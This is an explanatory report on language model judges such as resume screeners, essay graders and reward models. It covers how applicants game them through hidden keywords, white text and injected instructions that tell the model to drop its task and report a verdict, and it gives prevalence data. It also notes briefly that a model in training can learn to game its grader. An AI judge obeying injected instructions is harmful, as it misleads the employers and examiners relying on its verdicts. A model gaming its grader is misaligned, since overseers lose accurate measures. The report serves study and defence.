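# Language model judges whose subjects can write into their input

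## What is a language model judge, and how can its subjects write into its input?

A language model judge is a language model that scores, ranks, compares or accepts texts. Employers use such judges to sort job applications, schools use them to help mark essays, and AI developers use them to grade other models' answers. They are cheap, fast, and better at handling free text than older automatic methods, which mostly counted matching words. The person or model being judged usually writes much of the judge's input. An applicant writes the resume and a student writes the essay, so both can tailor their writing to the judge.

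The *subject* is the person or AI model whose work the judge assesses and who supplies some of the text the judge reads. A judge of job applications is called a *screener*, a judge of answers or essays is called a *grader*, and a judge whose scores are used to train another model is called a *reward model*.

### How a judge works

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes which token, a word or part of a word, is likely to come next. It adds one token, repeats the computation on the longer text, and continues until it has produced an answer. The text it starts from is the *prompt*. Developers train the model first on a great deal of ordinary writing and then on examples of good answers, after which it will usually continue a request with a response.

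To build a judge, a developer writes a prompt with gaps in it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) prints a typical one. It begins with instructions to act as an expert evaluator and rate a response from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. It then has two gaps, one for a question and one for the response, and ends with instructions to give some reasoning followed by a whole number. Ordinary software pastes each response into its gap and sends the whole text to the model. The model continues that text with its reasoning and a number, and the software copies out the number. A resume screener can work the same way, with a job description in the instructions and a resume in the gap.

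Some reward models are prompted judges of this sort. Others have no written criteria, and developers instead train them on examples of better and worse answers to output a score directly. The criteria are then implicit in the training data, as *JudgeStealer* (2026) explains, and the score usually comes without any explanation.

In the simplest form of judging, called pointwise, the judge scores one item. Privacy International's July 2026 investigation, *Humanless Resources?*, covers two recruitment platforms that give each CV a match score for the job. One of them, Talenteria, advertises that it uses ChatGPT for the first screening of candidates. In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) study graders that score an essay or a model's answer against a rubric, a written description of what earns each mark.

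Pairwise judges pick the better of two items. Christodoulou and Wheadon (2026), in *The black box of AI assessment*, describe how their company, No More Marking, has AI and human judges choose between two pieces of children's writing. Developers also compare language models this way. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeProfile*, had 21 judges compare some 50,000 pairs of responses, each pair answering the same query. Many of the pairs have no objectively correct winner. Pairwise choices can also be used in training, through learning from AI feedback, in which a model's preferences replace human ones (*Fairness or Fluency?*, 2026).

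A listwise judge ranks a whole pool of subjects together. In *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026) put a job description for an IT support specialist and ten resumes into one prompt and asked for a strict ranking from first to tenth. Each subject therefore writes into the same input as its nine competitors.

When a task has a right answer, the developer can add it to the prompt and have the judge check the submission against it. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) deals with judges that mark students' mathematical solutions this way and have to give partial credit for incomplete reasoning. The reference answer is a part of the judge's input that the subject did not write. No such answer exists for a resume, and probably none exists for a research paper.

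Language models also act as judges in peer review when reviewers give them manuscripts to assess. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) mentions a 2025 case in which researchers planted text for these models in their papers to manipulate the reviews.

The effect of a judge's verdict depends on how people are involved in the decision. *New AI tool helps teachers mark geography essays* (Tushara, 2026) describes Markly, a tool from Singapore's education ministry that helps teachers give detailed feedback on essays, so students receive the feedback through a teacher. In hiring, people are often less involved. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), gathered evidence from more than 30 employers for *Recruitment rewired*. It concluded in March 2026 that many employers with automated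 recruitment likely let software decide without meaningful human involvement. That finding covers all kinds of automated tools, including language models.

### One channel for instructions and data

The employer's part of the prompt tells the model what to do, while the applicant's part should only be material to work on. But the way the model computes its answer doesn't guarantee that it will treat the two parts this way.

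*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (Pant, Lohani and Kumar, 2026) describes how a model mixes trusted and untrusted text. The prompt is written as x = s‖u, meaning the developer's trusted text s followed by untrusted outside text u. The model first turns every token into a list of numbers, its embedding, using the same table for both parts. The word "answer" therefore gets the same numbers whoever wrote it, with no label to mark its source. Then, in the attention step, each position in the text takes in information from other positions. At the position where the verdict will appear, the model computes a weighted sum that includes contributions from the tokens in both s and u.

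The applicant has to write some of the judge's input, because the judge cannot assess a resume without reading it. The resume therefore has to influence the verdict. The problem is that it can do so as evidence or as a command, and both reach the judge through the same input.

A model can often work out from the context who wrote what. Pant and colleagues derive a limit on how well. Suppose that a piece of text is equally likely to be trusted or untrusted, and that an ideal guesser sees only the model's internal representation of it. The guesser's rate of error is then

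P = ½ (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two kinds of representation lie. It is 0 when they are distributed identically and 1 when they do not overlap at all. With a TV of 0.9 the ideal guesser still errs 5% of the time, and only a TV of exactly 1 brings the errors to zero. For bare tokens the overlap is obvious, since employers and applicants use the same words. For the representations deeper in the model, which also reflect position and context, the paper assumes the overlap and does not prove it. Its theorem also concerns outputs such as refusals and permissions to use tools, and a score is neither. The argument supports "no guarantee" and gives no forecast of how often a real judge goes wrong. Pant and colleagues themselves allow that some defences work better than others in practice.

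Developers try to mark the boundary by putting delimiters (marker strings) around the submission, labeling each stretch of text with a role such as "user" or "tool", or adding a warning that the submission is only data. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) rates all of these as useful engineering that creates no hard security boundary. The markers, labels and warnings are themselves tokens in the same stream, and Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, argue that models infer the source of a text more from how it sounds than from its label. Barach (2026), in *ResumeShield*, is more hopeful. He argues that a resume does harm only if some of its text lands in the region of the prompt reserved for instructions, and that a fence around the resume keeps it out of that region whatever it contains. This is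 true of the prompt's layout, but Pant and colleagues say nobody can guarantee that the model's computation follows that layout.

SQL injection is a similar, older security problem, in which a visitor types database commands into a form on a website and the database runs them. Parameterised queries prevent this by fixing the structure of the command before the visitor's text goes in, so that the database never interprets that text as a command. This works because SQL has a grammar that lets a program tell code from data. Natural language has no such grammar, as *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) points out. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, uses the scoring of CVs as his example and thinks there is a good chance that the language model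 version will never have an equally complete fix.

His main advice is to have ordinary software limit what the model can do after it has taken in outside text. This makes sense for a system that sends emails or moves money. It helps less with a judge, whose only power may be to give a verdict, because that verdict is what the subject wants to influence.

### Four things a subject can do

Suppose Ruth Adeyemi applies for a job as a payroll officer. The advertisement asks for three years of payroll work and some knowledge of pension rules. Her resume lists four years in the accounts department of a furniture wholesaler, where she ran the monthly payroll for 60 people. It doesn't mention pensions. The screener gives the resume a middling score, and she wants a better one.

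She can improve the work. For example, she takes an evening course in pension administration, passes the exam and adds a line about it to her resume. *Improvement* is a change that raises the score by raising real quality, and nobody objects to it. Adding a true and relevant fact that she had forgotten to mention also counts as improvement, because the resume then describes her more accurately.

Or she can leave the facts alone and change the language. She can describe the payroll for 60 people as a strategic operation that she led from end to end, and add a first line calling herself an outstanding professional. This is *persuasive wording*, meaning visible style, self-praise or argument that raises the score without adding evidence. People disagree about whether it is legitimate. Most applicants polish their resumes, and people did so long before software read them. But if the new wording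 moves her up the ranking, she passes another applicant for reasons unrelated to payroll.

Language models have intensified the dispute because they polish resumes for free. *87% of Employers Use AI to Hire* (O'Bannon, 2026) reports a Resume Genius survey in which 87% of hiring managers used AI somewhere in recruitment and 82% worried about candidates who use it. "Employers can't have it both ways," said Eva Chan, the company's career expert. In another survey, of 600 American hiring managers, nearly 20% said they would reject a candidate over an AI-generated resume or cover letter, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce. Both surveys come from firms that sell help with resumes, and both are about who wrote the text, which is slightly different from whether it flatters the applicant. A model told to fit a resume to a job advertisement may also add things the applicant never did, which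 is why Pappalardo (2026), in *Resume optimization with large language models disrupts candidate rankings in recruitment*, checks every rewritten sentence against the original resume.

Ruth's third option is to include false or concealed content. She could claim two years in a pensions office where she never worked, which is an ordinary lie that an interviewer may catch. She could also hide a list of pension skills in the file so that the employer's software extracts it but a person looking at the page doesn't see it. This is *data injection*, concealed content that contains no instructions but that she means the judge to count. Both are deceptive, and the hidden list deceives even if every skill on it is real, because the software and the recruiter get different resumes.

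Last, she can address the judge by adding a sentence that tells the model what to do or what verdict to give. This is called *instruction injection*. Applicants tend to hide such sentences, but they are deceptive even when visible, because they offer no information about the applicant and work only if the model treats an applicant's words as the employer's.

*Manipulation*, or gaming, means changing the submitted text to raise the score without raising the quality the judge is meant to measure. Everything Ruth did after the evening course counts, so the term includes persuasive wording, which many employers accept. Calling a change manipulation does not imply that it is wrong.

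The line between improving the work and merely influencing the judge depends on the kind of work. A resume only describes someone's work, but an essay or a research paper is the work itself, so a student who rewrites an unclear paragraph has improved it, and a good grader should reward that. The grader should not reward an essay for repeatedly claiming to be rigorous. An AI model in training can learn to do either without anyone intending it, because training reinforces whatever earned a high score.

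### What researchers mean by "prompt injection"

Researchers define "prompt injection" differently, so their figures can't be compared reliably without checking what each one counts. Zhang and colleagues count hidden keywords as well as hidden instructions, so their prevalence figures include many resumes that contain no instructions to the model. Baxi and colleagues define it as self-promotional text that introduces no new qualifications. They test a plain statement of praise, which is persuasive wording in the sense above, and an order to the model, which is instruction injection. Barach has the narrowest definition, text that the model follows as an instruction, and treats visible false claims as a separate problem of truthfulness. Pant and colleagues also include strings of characters that mean nothing to a human reader but change what the model does.

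### Terms for choices and for detection

Ruth's options differ in *manipulation cost*, which is the effort, money or risk a change requires of the subject. Examples are an evening of rewriting and the chance that a recruiter finds the hidden list. Her *best response* is the change that brings her the most benefit after subtracting its manipulation cost. *Strategic classification* is the theory of decision rules applied to people who change their observable features in response to the rule. A *signal* is an observable act that reveals quality because it takes less effort, money or risk for better subjects. The pension exam is a signal if people who understand payroll can pass it with less study than people who do not.

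An employer who checks resumes for manipulation can flag honest ones or miss manipulated ones. *Precision* is the share of flagged items that are manipulated, and *recall* is the share of manipulated items that the detector flags. Suppose 30 of 1,000 resumes contain hidden text, and a detector flags ten resumes, nine of which are among the 30. Its precision is 90%, but its recall is only 30%, so it misses 21 of the 30.

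## What does the theory of strategic classification predict?

Strategic classification treats the choice of a rule and the response to it as a game. For example, an employer picks a rule for accepting applicants, the applicants learn it and change what they submit, and the employer then applies the rule to the changed submissions. The theory works out which rule the employer should pick if it anticipates these changes. The theory is older than language model judges, and most of it represents each applicant as a short list of numbers, so parts of it fit resumes and essays badly.

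### The game

*Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems* (Brückner and Scheffer, 2011) presents an early version of the theory, in which an email provider trains a spam filter and a sender can then probe it and rewrite messages to get past it. Economists call this a *Stackelberg game*, in which a leader commits to a move and a follower sees it before responding. The provider should work out how senders would rewrite their messages in response to each filter it could build, then pick the filter that does best on the rewritten messages. On four collections of email, two of the three filters built this way beat standard filters trained as if future spam would look like past spam. The advantage was slight on the collection that covered the shortest period, probably because the spam had little time to change.

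*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) sets out the general theory. It opens with the example of a school that wants to base admissions on the number of books in a child's home, because that number correlates with success at school. Books are cheap, so parents who hear of the rule can fill an attic with unread ones.

In the general game, the leader publishes a rule f, which gives a verdict on any set of features. A subject with features x then moves to the features x′ that maximise

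f(x′) − c(x, x′)

where c(x, x′) is the manipulation cost of getting from x to x′. This x′ is the subject's best response. The leader's aim is for the verdict on x′ to match the truth about the original x, and its best rule is the one that is right most often once every subject has responded. Hardt and colleagues count acceptance as +1 and rejection as −1, so a subject gains 2 by getting in and will pay anything less than that. The example below counts them as 1 and 0, which keeps the arithmetic simple.

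### A worked example

Suppose that the quality of applicants is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that those at 0.5 or above are qualified. Each resume shows a score on the same scale, equal to the applicant's quality unless the applicant inflates it. Acceptance is worth 1 and inflating the score costs 5 per unit. Nobody will pay more than 1, so nobody moves further than 1/5 = 0.2. (If the cost exactly equals the benefit, assume the applicant moves.)

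An employer who ignores the inflation sets the threshold at 0.5. Everyone at 0.3 or above then gets in, including unqualified people who make up a fifth of all applicants. If the employer sets the threshold at 0.7 instead, only applicants at 0.5 or above can reach it. The employer then accepts exactly the qualified applicants, even though many of the resumes it reads are inflated.

This burdens the qualified applicants between 0.5 and 0.7. They have to inflate their scores by 0.1 on average, at a cost of 0.5, or half of what acceptance is worth, and doing so makes them no better at the job. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) shows that more cautious rules generally help the institution but harm the people it classifies.

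If manipulation costs k per unit, applicants can raise their scores by up to 1/k, and the right threshold is 0.5 + 1/k. This threshold rises as k falls, and reaches 1, the top of the scale, when k is 2. When k is below 2, no threshold on the scale is high enough. When k is 1, every applicant can cross the whole scale, so any threshold up to 1 lets everybody in, and a threshold above 1 keeps everybody out. Either way, the employer is wrong about half the applicants and could have done as well without reading the resumes. A longer scale would help only if the extra points were also costly to fake.

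Suppose the cost is 5 again, but a second group of applicants, equally large and equally good, has a cost of only 2.5 per unit, perhaps because friends in recruitment tell them what to write. They can move 0.4. At a threshold of 0.7 the employer still judges the first group perfectly, but it accepts everyone in the second group from 0.3 upwards, so a fifth of that group gets in without being qualified. At 0.9 it judges the second group perfectly but rejects everyone in the first group between 0.5 and 0.7, all of them qualified. At 0.8 it makes half of each mistake. Every threshold from 0.7 to 0.9 gives the same total, one wrong decision in ten, and no other threshold does better. Within that range the employer only chooses which group gets the errors. *Gaming Helps! Learning from Strategic Interactions in Natural Dynamics* (2020) summarises earlier proofs that, in general, unequal ability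 to game leads to unfair outcomes. Separate thresholds of 0.7 and 0.9 would remove the errors, but the employer would have to know which group each applicant belongs to.

### How far the shifted threshold generalises

Hardt and colleagues prove that shifting a threshold is the right response for a whole class of costs, which they call separable. In the simplest case every set of features has a price g, and moving costs the difference in price, or nothing if the new features are cheaper:

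c(x, x′) = max{0, g(x′) − g(x)}

A subject who can acquire one set of features can then acquire any other set that takes the same effort, so a rule that accepts one and rejects the other achieves nothing. The employer only has to decide how much effort to require, and Hardt and colleagues give a fast algorithm that finds a nearly optimal threshold from examples of qualified and unqualified subjects.

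The assumption is strong. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) points out that it makes moving between any two sets of features free in at least one direction, and calls this unrealistic. For example, either a payroll clerk could turn her resume into a tax adviser's for free, or the tax adviser could do the reverse. For general cost functions, Hardt and colleagues prove that even getting close to the best rule is NP-hard, even if the leader already knows who is qualified. Computer scientists take NP-hardness to mean that no fast method works in every case.

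They also tried their method on 7,076 short reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, half of them spam. They set the cost of changing each feature by hand, giving the number of followers a cost of 1 and the number of words only 0.1, since a spammer can lengthen or shorten a message without losing anything. Their classifier beat a standard one even when there was little gaming and when the true costs differed from the assumed ones. The gaming was simulated, so the experiment is weak evidence of what real spammers would do, but it supports the practical advice to rely on features that are hard to fake.

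### Gaming and improvement

In the worked example, applicants who move never get better at the job. Real applicants sometimes do, like Ruth Adeyemi with her pension course, and an employer would like a rule that encourages such improvement.

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, ask when such a rule exists. Their subject divides a fixed amount of effort among several activities, and the evaluator sees only the results. For example, a student's grade might depend on a test and on homework. An hour of studying adds 2 points to each mark. An hour of cheating on the test adds 3 points to the test alone, and an hour of copying homework adds 3 points to the homework alone, so studying is the slower way to raise either mark. But matching one hour of study takes 2/3 of an hour of cheating plus 2/3 of an hour of copying, or 4/3 hours.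 If the teacher weights the two marks equally, the student does best to study. The same is true of any weighting that gives the test between a third and two thirds of the grade, provided the points add up. If the grade depends only on the test, the student does best to cheat.

Now suppose studying adds only 1 point to each mark. Cheating and copying can then produce the same marks as an hour of study in 2/3 of an hour, which leaves the student time to raise the marks further. No grading scheme that rewards higher marks can make studying the best response. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that when no such swap is available, a weighted sum of the marks is enough to make studying the best response. For a resume screener, this suggests adding a second measure that the same skill would raise, such as a short payroll exercise, because flattering wording doesn't help with the exercise.

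Their evaluator has to know which activities produce which results. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, show how demanding that requirement is. They use cause and effect to distinguish improvement from gaming. In their example, a software company favours applicants who contribute to open-source projects. Contributing may make people better programmers, or better programmers may contribute more. Both would produce the same correlation in the company's records, but rewarding contributions produces better programmers only in the first case.

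They then prove that anyone who can reliably design rules that encourage improvement can also work out causes. Their argument uses a hypothetical procedure that returns such a rule whenever one exists. Someone could apply it to two related quantities, with costs set so that subjects can change only the first. If the procedure finds a rule that improves the second, the first must cause the second; if it finds none, the second causes the first. Records alone generally can't show which way causation runs, so the procedure must use causal information from another source. Miller and colleagues don't conclude that the task is impossible, since experiments can reveal causes. *Gaming Helps!* proposes using subjects' own responses to find out which features matter.

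Miller and colleagues show with an example that a rule can encourage improvement even if it relies entirely on a symptom of quality rather than a cause, provided that faking the symptom alone is harder or riskier than raising the quality along with it. Putting the words "passed an exam in pension administration" on a resume teaches Ruth nothing about pensions, but rewarding those words leads people to study if lying about the exam is riskier than taking it, and to lie if it isn't.

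Subjects who can either improve or manipulate may choose according to how close they are to acceptance. In the model in *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025), improvement always works but takes more effort than manipulation, which may fail. Subjects just below the threshold always manipulate, since they are likely to succeed. Some of those further down improve instead if improvement takes little enough effort; otherwise nobody does. Moving the threshold changes which subjects manipulate, but whether any improve depends only on how much effort the two options take and how effective they are.

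### Manipulation graphs

A cost per unit works better for a score than for a document. In 2021 Zhang and Conitzer introduced a looser description called a manipulation graph, which *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) also uses. Every possible submission is a point. An arrow runs from x to x′ if a subject who starts with x can submit x′ instead, and each point has an arrow to itself because the subject can always leave the submission alone. If any arrow from x leads to a submission that the judge accepts, the subject follows it.

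Ruth's honest resume has an arrow to a polished version and another to a version with an invented job in a pensions office. The honest resume of an applicant who has never run a payroll has an arrow to much the same invented version. The employer can accept Ruth and reject him only by accepting something that she can submit and he can't. That might be a certificate that the employer can check, but it can't be a hidden instruction, because anyone can add one.

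The graph also shows how many different starting points lead to the same submission. A chatbot that turns thousands of different careers into nearly identical polished pages makes this number very large. Shao and colleagues find that, in the worst case, hiding the judge's rule so that subjects have to guess it from past rules can multiply the judge's mistakes by a factor as large as this number.

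### Retraining on applicants who respond

Instead of predicting how applicants will respond, an employer could retrain its software on recent applications and let it catch up. Perdomo and colleagues worked out the theory of this in 2020 under the name *performative prediction*, meaning prediction that changes what it predicts. Qian, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Federated Bilevel Performative Prediction*, summarise the results and extend them. Let D(θ) be the data that appear when rule θ is in use. Each round of retraining picks the rule that makes the smallest error on the data from the previous rule:

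θ(next) = the rule θ′ with the lowest expected loss on D(θ)

A rule is *performatively stable* if retraining on the data it produces gives the same rule. Under certain conditions on the loss, retraining approaches a stable rule quickly as long as the data shift only a little when the rule changes. If the data shift a lot, retraining may never converge.

A stable rule may still be worse than the best one. Take the worked example again at a cost of 5 per unit, and suppose the employer eventually learns every applicant's true quality. It starts with a threshold of 0.5. Applicants from 0.3 to 0.5 inflate their scores to exactly 0.5, and the employer finds a pile of unqualified people there. It raises the threshold to 0.51, and a new pile forms at 0.51, this time with a few qualified people in it. The employer keeps going as long as most of the pile is unqualified. At 0.6 the pile holds applicants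 from 0.4 to 0.6, half of them qualified, and raising the threshold no longer looks worthwhile. Retraining stops there, with a tenth of all applicants wrongly accepted. A threshold of 0.7 would have produced no errors, but the employer can't see this in its data, because the data at each step show only how people responded to the current threshold. (A yes-or-no threshold doesn't meet the conditions of the convergence theorem, but the gap between stable and best rules appears under those conditions too, and it grows with the sensitivity of the data.)

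### Does the theory fit text read by a language model?

The theory needs a manipulation cost that rises with the size of the lie. Inflating a resume with false jobs may work like this, since a bigger lie is harder to keep up in an interview. Instruction injection does not. Adding a sentence takes a minute whether the applicant's quality is 0.1 or 0.49, and the main cost is the risk of getting caught. Let p be the chance that the instruction works, q the chance that someone finds it, and L the loss to the applicant in that case. With acceptance worth 1, the attempt pays if

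p > qL

The threshold does not appear in this comparison. Unless the instruction works less often for weak resumes, or weak applicants have less to lose, everyone below the threshold faces the same comparison, so raising it only increases the number of people who have a reason to cheat. The employer can still try to lower p or to raise q and L.

The verdict may also be partly random, because many systems draw each token at random from the probabilities the model computes. Suppose that in the worked example, inflating a score works only half the time. The attempt is then worth 0.5 on average, so applicants will try to raise their scores by at most 0.1. At a threshold of 0.5, the employer accepts half of the unqualified applicants between 0.4 and 0.5. At 0.6, it rejects half of the qualified applicants between 0.5 and 0.6. Both thresholds, and all those between them, give 5% wrong decisions.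 No threshold gives fewer, whereas the employer had a rule that made no wrong decisions when inflating a score always worked.

In the basic game, the subject knows the rule and the leader knows the subject's costs. *Oneshot Strategic Classification under Unknown Costs* (2024) notes that most work in the field assumes the leader knows these costs. *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (2017) drops that assumption. Its leader knows neither the subjects' true features nor their costs, and learns by trying one rule after another and watching the responses. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) instead relaxes the assumption about the subjects, who may not fully know the rule or which of their efforts affect which features.

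A language model judge goes further than either. The employer has written a prompt, but the rule f is whatever the model does with that prompt and a resume, and nobody can write that rule down. An applicant therefore can't calculate a best response, but she can search for a good one. If she guesses that the employer screens with a well-known chatbot, she can ask the same chatbot to score several versions of her resume and send the one that scores highest. This may bring her closer to a best response than she could get with an older screener whose software she couldn't try herself.

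The cost of changing one text into another, c(x, x′), is the hardest part of the theory to specify. Theorists usually use some measure of distance. Brückner and Scheffer recorded which words each email contained and based the sender's cost on the squared distance between the old and new lists of words. That made some sense for a filter that looked only at words, but it makes little sense when language models both write and judge the text. A chatbot can replace every sentence of a resume for free, even though the new word list is far from the old one. Inserting the word "not" barely changes the list but can reverse the meaning of a qualification. Manipulation graphs avoid distances, but someone would have to specify which of an astronomical number of texts each applicant could submit.

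An employer can't use the theory to decide where to set the threshold for a language model judge. I would trust the theory's comparisons more than its numbers. The most important comparison here is that a score stops distinguishing between people once it is easy enough for everyone to fake.

### Do subjects best-respond at all?

The theory also assumes that subjects weigh costs and benefits correctly. Lv, Mao and colleagues (2026) dispute this in *Beyond Rational Illusion*, using prospect theory, a psychological account of how people choose under risk. People often react more strongly to a possible loss of $80 than to an equally likely gain of $100. They also judge outcomes against their own expectations and overrate small chances.

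Applicants' mistakes in either direction hurt an employer who has planned for rational applicants. Suppose the threshold is 0.7, as in the worked example, but the costs feel twice as large to applicants as they are. Applicants will move only 0.1, and the employer will reject the qualified people between 0.5 and 0.6, a tenth of all applicants. Lv and colleagues call this over-defence. If applicants are instead so afraid of rejection that they act as if acceptance were worth 1.5, they will move 0.3, and the employer will accept unqualified people from 0.4 upwards, which is under-defence. Lv and colleagues prove that both can make a rule less accurate than its designer expects, but their proofs don't show how common either is among job applicants. They cite other work, including user studies by Ebrahimi and colleagues, as evidence that people depart from the rational model.

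Many applicants now ask a chatbot what to do, so its advice may matter as much as their own psychology. In *How Strategic Agents Respond*, Xie, Rauch and Zhang (2025) simulated 1,000 subjects in each of five settings and had three OpenAI models advise them on where to put their effort. The models knew the subject's features and the goal but not the rule. The table compares the average rise in score, on a scale from 0 to 1, with the rise from the theory's best response.

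| Setting | Theory | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 0.273 | 0.212 | 0.160 | 0.312 |
| Personal income | 0.023 | 0.017 | 0.017 | 0.014 |
| Law school | 0.081 | 0.072 | 0.078 | 0.083 |
| Loans | 0.095 | 0.010 | 0.007 | 0.002 |
| Public assistance | 0.215 | 0.219 | 0.220 | 0.179 |

The models can beat the theory's best response because that response weighs effort against gain, and the models sometimes recommended more effort than the gain was worth. They also spread the effort more widely. In hiring, the theory's best response put almost all the effort into computer skills, while GPT-5 divided it mainly between computer skills and education. Xie and colleagues conclude that the theory approximates the average subject who follows a model's advice reasonably well, but individuals less well.

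Loans are the exception. The theory's best response was mostly to take out more real estate loans, which raised the score without making the borrower much more likely to repay. GPT-5 had no access to the lender's rule and gave ordinary financial advice, mainly to reduce debt, use less of existing credit and increase income. Following this advice barely changed the score. But when Xie and colleagues measured real creditworthiness with a more complex model than the lender's rule, GPT-5's advice improved it by 0.092 and the theory's best response by only 0.025.

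These results concern a simple statistical formula that scores numbers in a table. Xie and colleagues say it is still an open question how well the best-response model fits real behaviour. Their simulated applicants had no resume to reword and no judge that could read an instruction, so the experiment leaves out the easiest tactics available to real applicants.

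## How have applicants gamed automated screeners, and how common is it now?

Applicants were hiding text in their resumes before language models became common in hiring. Older screening software looked for particular words, which applicants could add without having the skills. Automated essay scorers had a similar weakness. By the best count, about 1% of resumes contain hidden text. Most of that text is still keywords, and little of it is instructions to a model.

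### Keyword matching and white text

An *applicant tracking system* is software that stores a company's job applications and lets recruiters search and filter them. It extracts the text from each file and parses it, dividing it into fields such as skills, experience and education. It can then compare the fields with the job's requirements, often by checking for certain words. Language models haven't replaced all of this. According to Zhang and colleagues, modern screeners typically still parse resumes into fields, and often filter them by keywords or fixed rules as an early step.

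Suppose the filter that receives Ruth Adeyemi's application looks for ten terms from the advertisement and passes on any resume with at least seven. Ruth's resume has five, so the filter rejects it. She has done two of the other tasks, but she wrote "checking the accounts" where the advertisement says "reconciliation", and she forgot to mention the second task. Someone who has never worked in payroll could match all ten terms by pasting in the advertisement's list of requirements.

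The filter gives both applicants a reason to add words. Ruth can do so honestly, by using the employer's term for work she has done, but the other applicant can only do so by keyword stuffing, which means packing a resume with search terms whether or not they describe the person. In strategic classification terms, the number of matching words is a feature that applicants can change with almost no effort. The employer has also published most of the filter's rule in the job advertisement.

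Visible keyword stuffing carries some risk, because a recruiter may open the resume and dislike it. White text lowers that risk. Simple text extraction keeps the characters in a PDF and ignores their colour, so the filter receives white words that the recruiter can't see on a white page. Tiny type has the same effect.

Zhang and colleagues found hidden skills, work experience and other job-related text in resumes from as early as 2019. Hidden instructions seem to have spread later. Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, dates their rise to March 2023, when the researcher Arvind Narayanan showed that hidden text on a personal web page could make Microsoft's Bing chatbot give false information. Job applicants soon tried the same technique on screeners.

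### What happened with essay scorers

ETS, which runs the Graduate Record Examination (GRE), an admissions test for graduate schools, built an automated essay scorer called e-rater. The writing scholar Les Perelman, a critic of such programs, describes how they work in *Automated Essay Scoring and NAPLAN*. E-rater used statistics about an essay's vocabulary to place it in a score category, and compared its vocabulary with that of the highest-scoring essays. This part of the program ignored word order. Other parts measured other proxies, which are countable features that tend to accompany good writing. Students who know what the program counts can add those features without writing a better essay.

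ETS tested whether writers could fool its own essay scorer, e-rater. In *Stumping E-Rater* (2001), Powers, Burstein and colleagues told writing experts how e-rater worked and invited them to write essays that it would score too high or too low. The researchers then compared its scores with those of two trained readers. The experts were more successful at getting scores that were too high. Powers and colleagues concluded that e-rater, and perhaps other programs like it, might fail to evaluate essays accurately if it were the only scorer in a high-stakes test.

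One trick was repetition. ETS responded by changing e-rater to flag essays with this kind of repetition and send them straight to human raters, as Powers and colleagues (2014) report in a later chapter on the study.

Perelman also automated the attack with his BABEL Generator, a program that produces grammatical nonsense. He reports on his website that its essays consistently got high scores from every scoring program he tried, including e-rater and a commercial rival, IntelliMetric. At the time, e-rater supplied one of the two scores for each GRE essay, so a nonsense essay would still have had to get past a human rater.

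ETS's researchers again responded by developing a way to flag the essays. In *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays*, Cahill, Chodorow and Flor (2018) found that an automated scorer could identify BABEL essays without adversely affecting a large set of essays written in good faith. Cahill and colleagues received a patent for such a detector in 2023. Perelman replied in *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* that the flag "solves a problem that does not exist", because BABEL was a research tool that no student could use in the exam. He had built it to show that students could get a high score on any paper, however incoherent, by including the right proxies for good writing.

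I think Perelman has the stronger argument. A detector for BABEL essays doesn't remove the proxies, and students can exploit those without BABEL. Cahill and colleagues nearly concede this when they call BABEL "just one type of gaming strategy" and urge developers to make their systems measure more of what makes writing good. But neither the experts' essays nor Perelman's program shows how often real students tried to game the scoring.

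A language model takes word order into account, so plain nonsense is less likely to get a high score from one. It may still rely on other proxies for quality, such as fluent or confident prose.

### How many resumes contain hidden text?

Zhang and colleagues measured how often applicants try to game screeners through their resumes. They examined 196,682 resumes from hireEZ, a recruiting software company, after the company had removed names and contact details. One set came from a hireEZ product that matches applicants to jobs. The other came from many employers' applicant tracking systems and goes back much further.

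| | Matching product | Applicant tracking systems |
|---|---|---|
| Period | July 2024 to November 2025 | July 2019 to December 2025 |
| Resumes | 83,277 | 113,405 |
| Flagged for hidden text | 993 (1.19%) | 1,037 (0.91%) |
| Data injection, share of flagged | 90.5% | 95.7% |
| Instruction injection, share of flagged | 9.5% | 4.3% |

The total is 2,030 resumes, or about 1%. Zhang and colleagues call this a lower bound because their detector may miss cases, but their hand checks suggest roughly one flag in seven is a false alarm.

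The count covers only hidden text, not visible keyword stuffing, invented jobs or flattering prose from a chatbot, so it doesn't show that 99% of applicants are honest. The data come from a single company, but the two sets of resumes give similar rates despite differing a good deal in age and origin.

### Mostly keywords, few commands

More than nine in ten flagged resumes contain data injection. The hidden text is most often a list of skills, but it can also be work experience, degrees and certificates, or requirements copied word for word from a job posting. An applicant trying to beat a keyword filter in 2019 would have had reason to hide any of these.

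Instruction injection, which gets most of the attention from researchers, is rare. Based on the percentages in the table, about 140 resumes contain it, or one in 1,400. Around 60% of these combine several tactics, such as telling the model to disregard its task and giving it a verdict to report. About 28% only make a demand, with no attempt at technique.

Zhang and colleagues found no machine-optimised attacks, although researchers have published many. In such an attack, a program searches for text that pushes a particular model towards a chosen answer, and the result often looks like gibberish to a person. Judging by this study, applicants write their hidden text in ordinary language.

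Applicants have a good reason to prefer hidden keywords to hidden commands. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a parser probably discards a stray command because it belongs in no field, whereas a hidden skill ends up in the skills field and counts under almost any system. But applicants who use keywords may not know this, and may simply be following advice that long predates language models.

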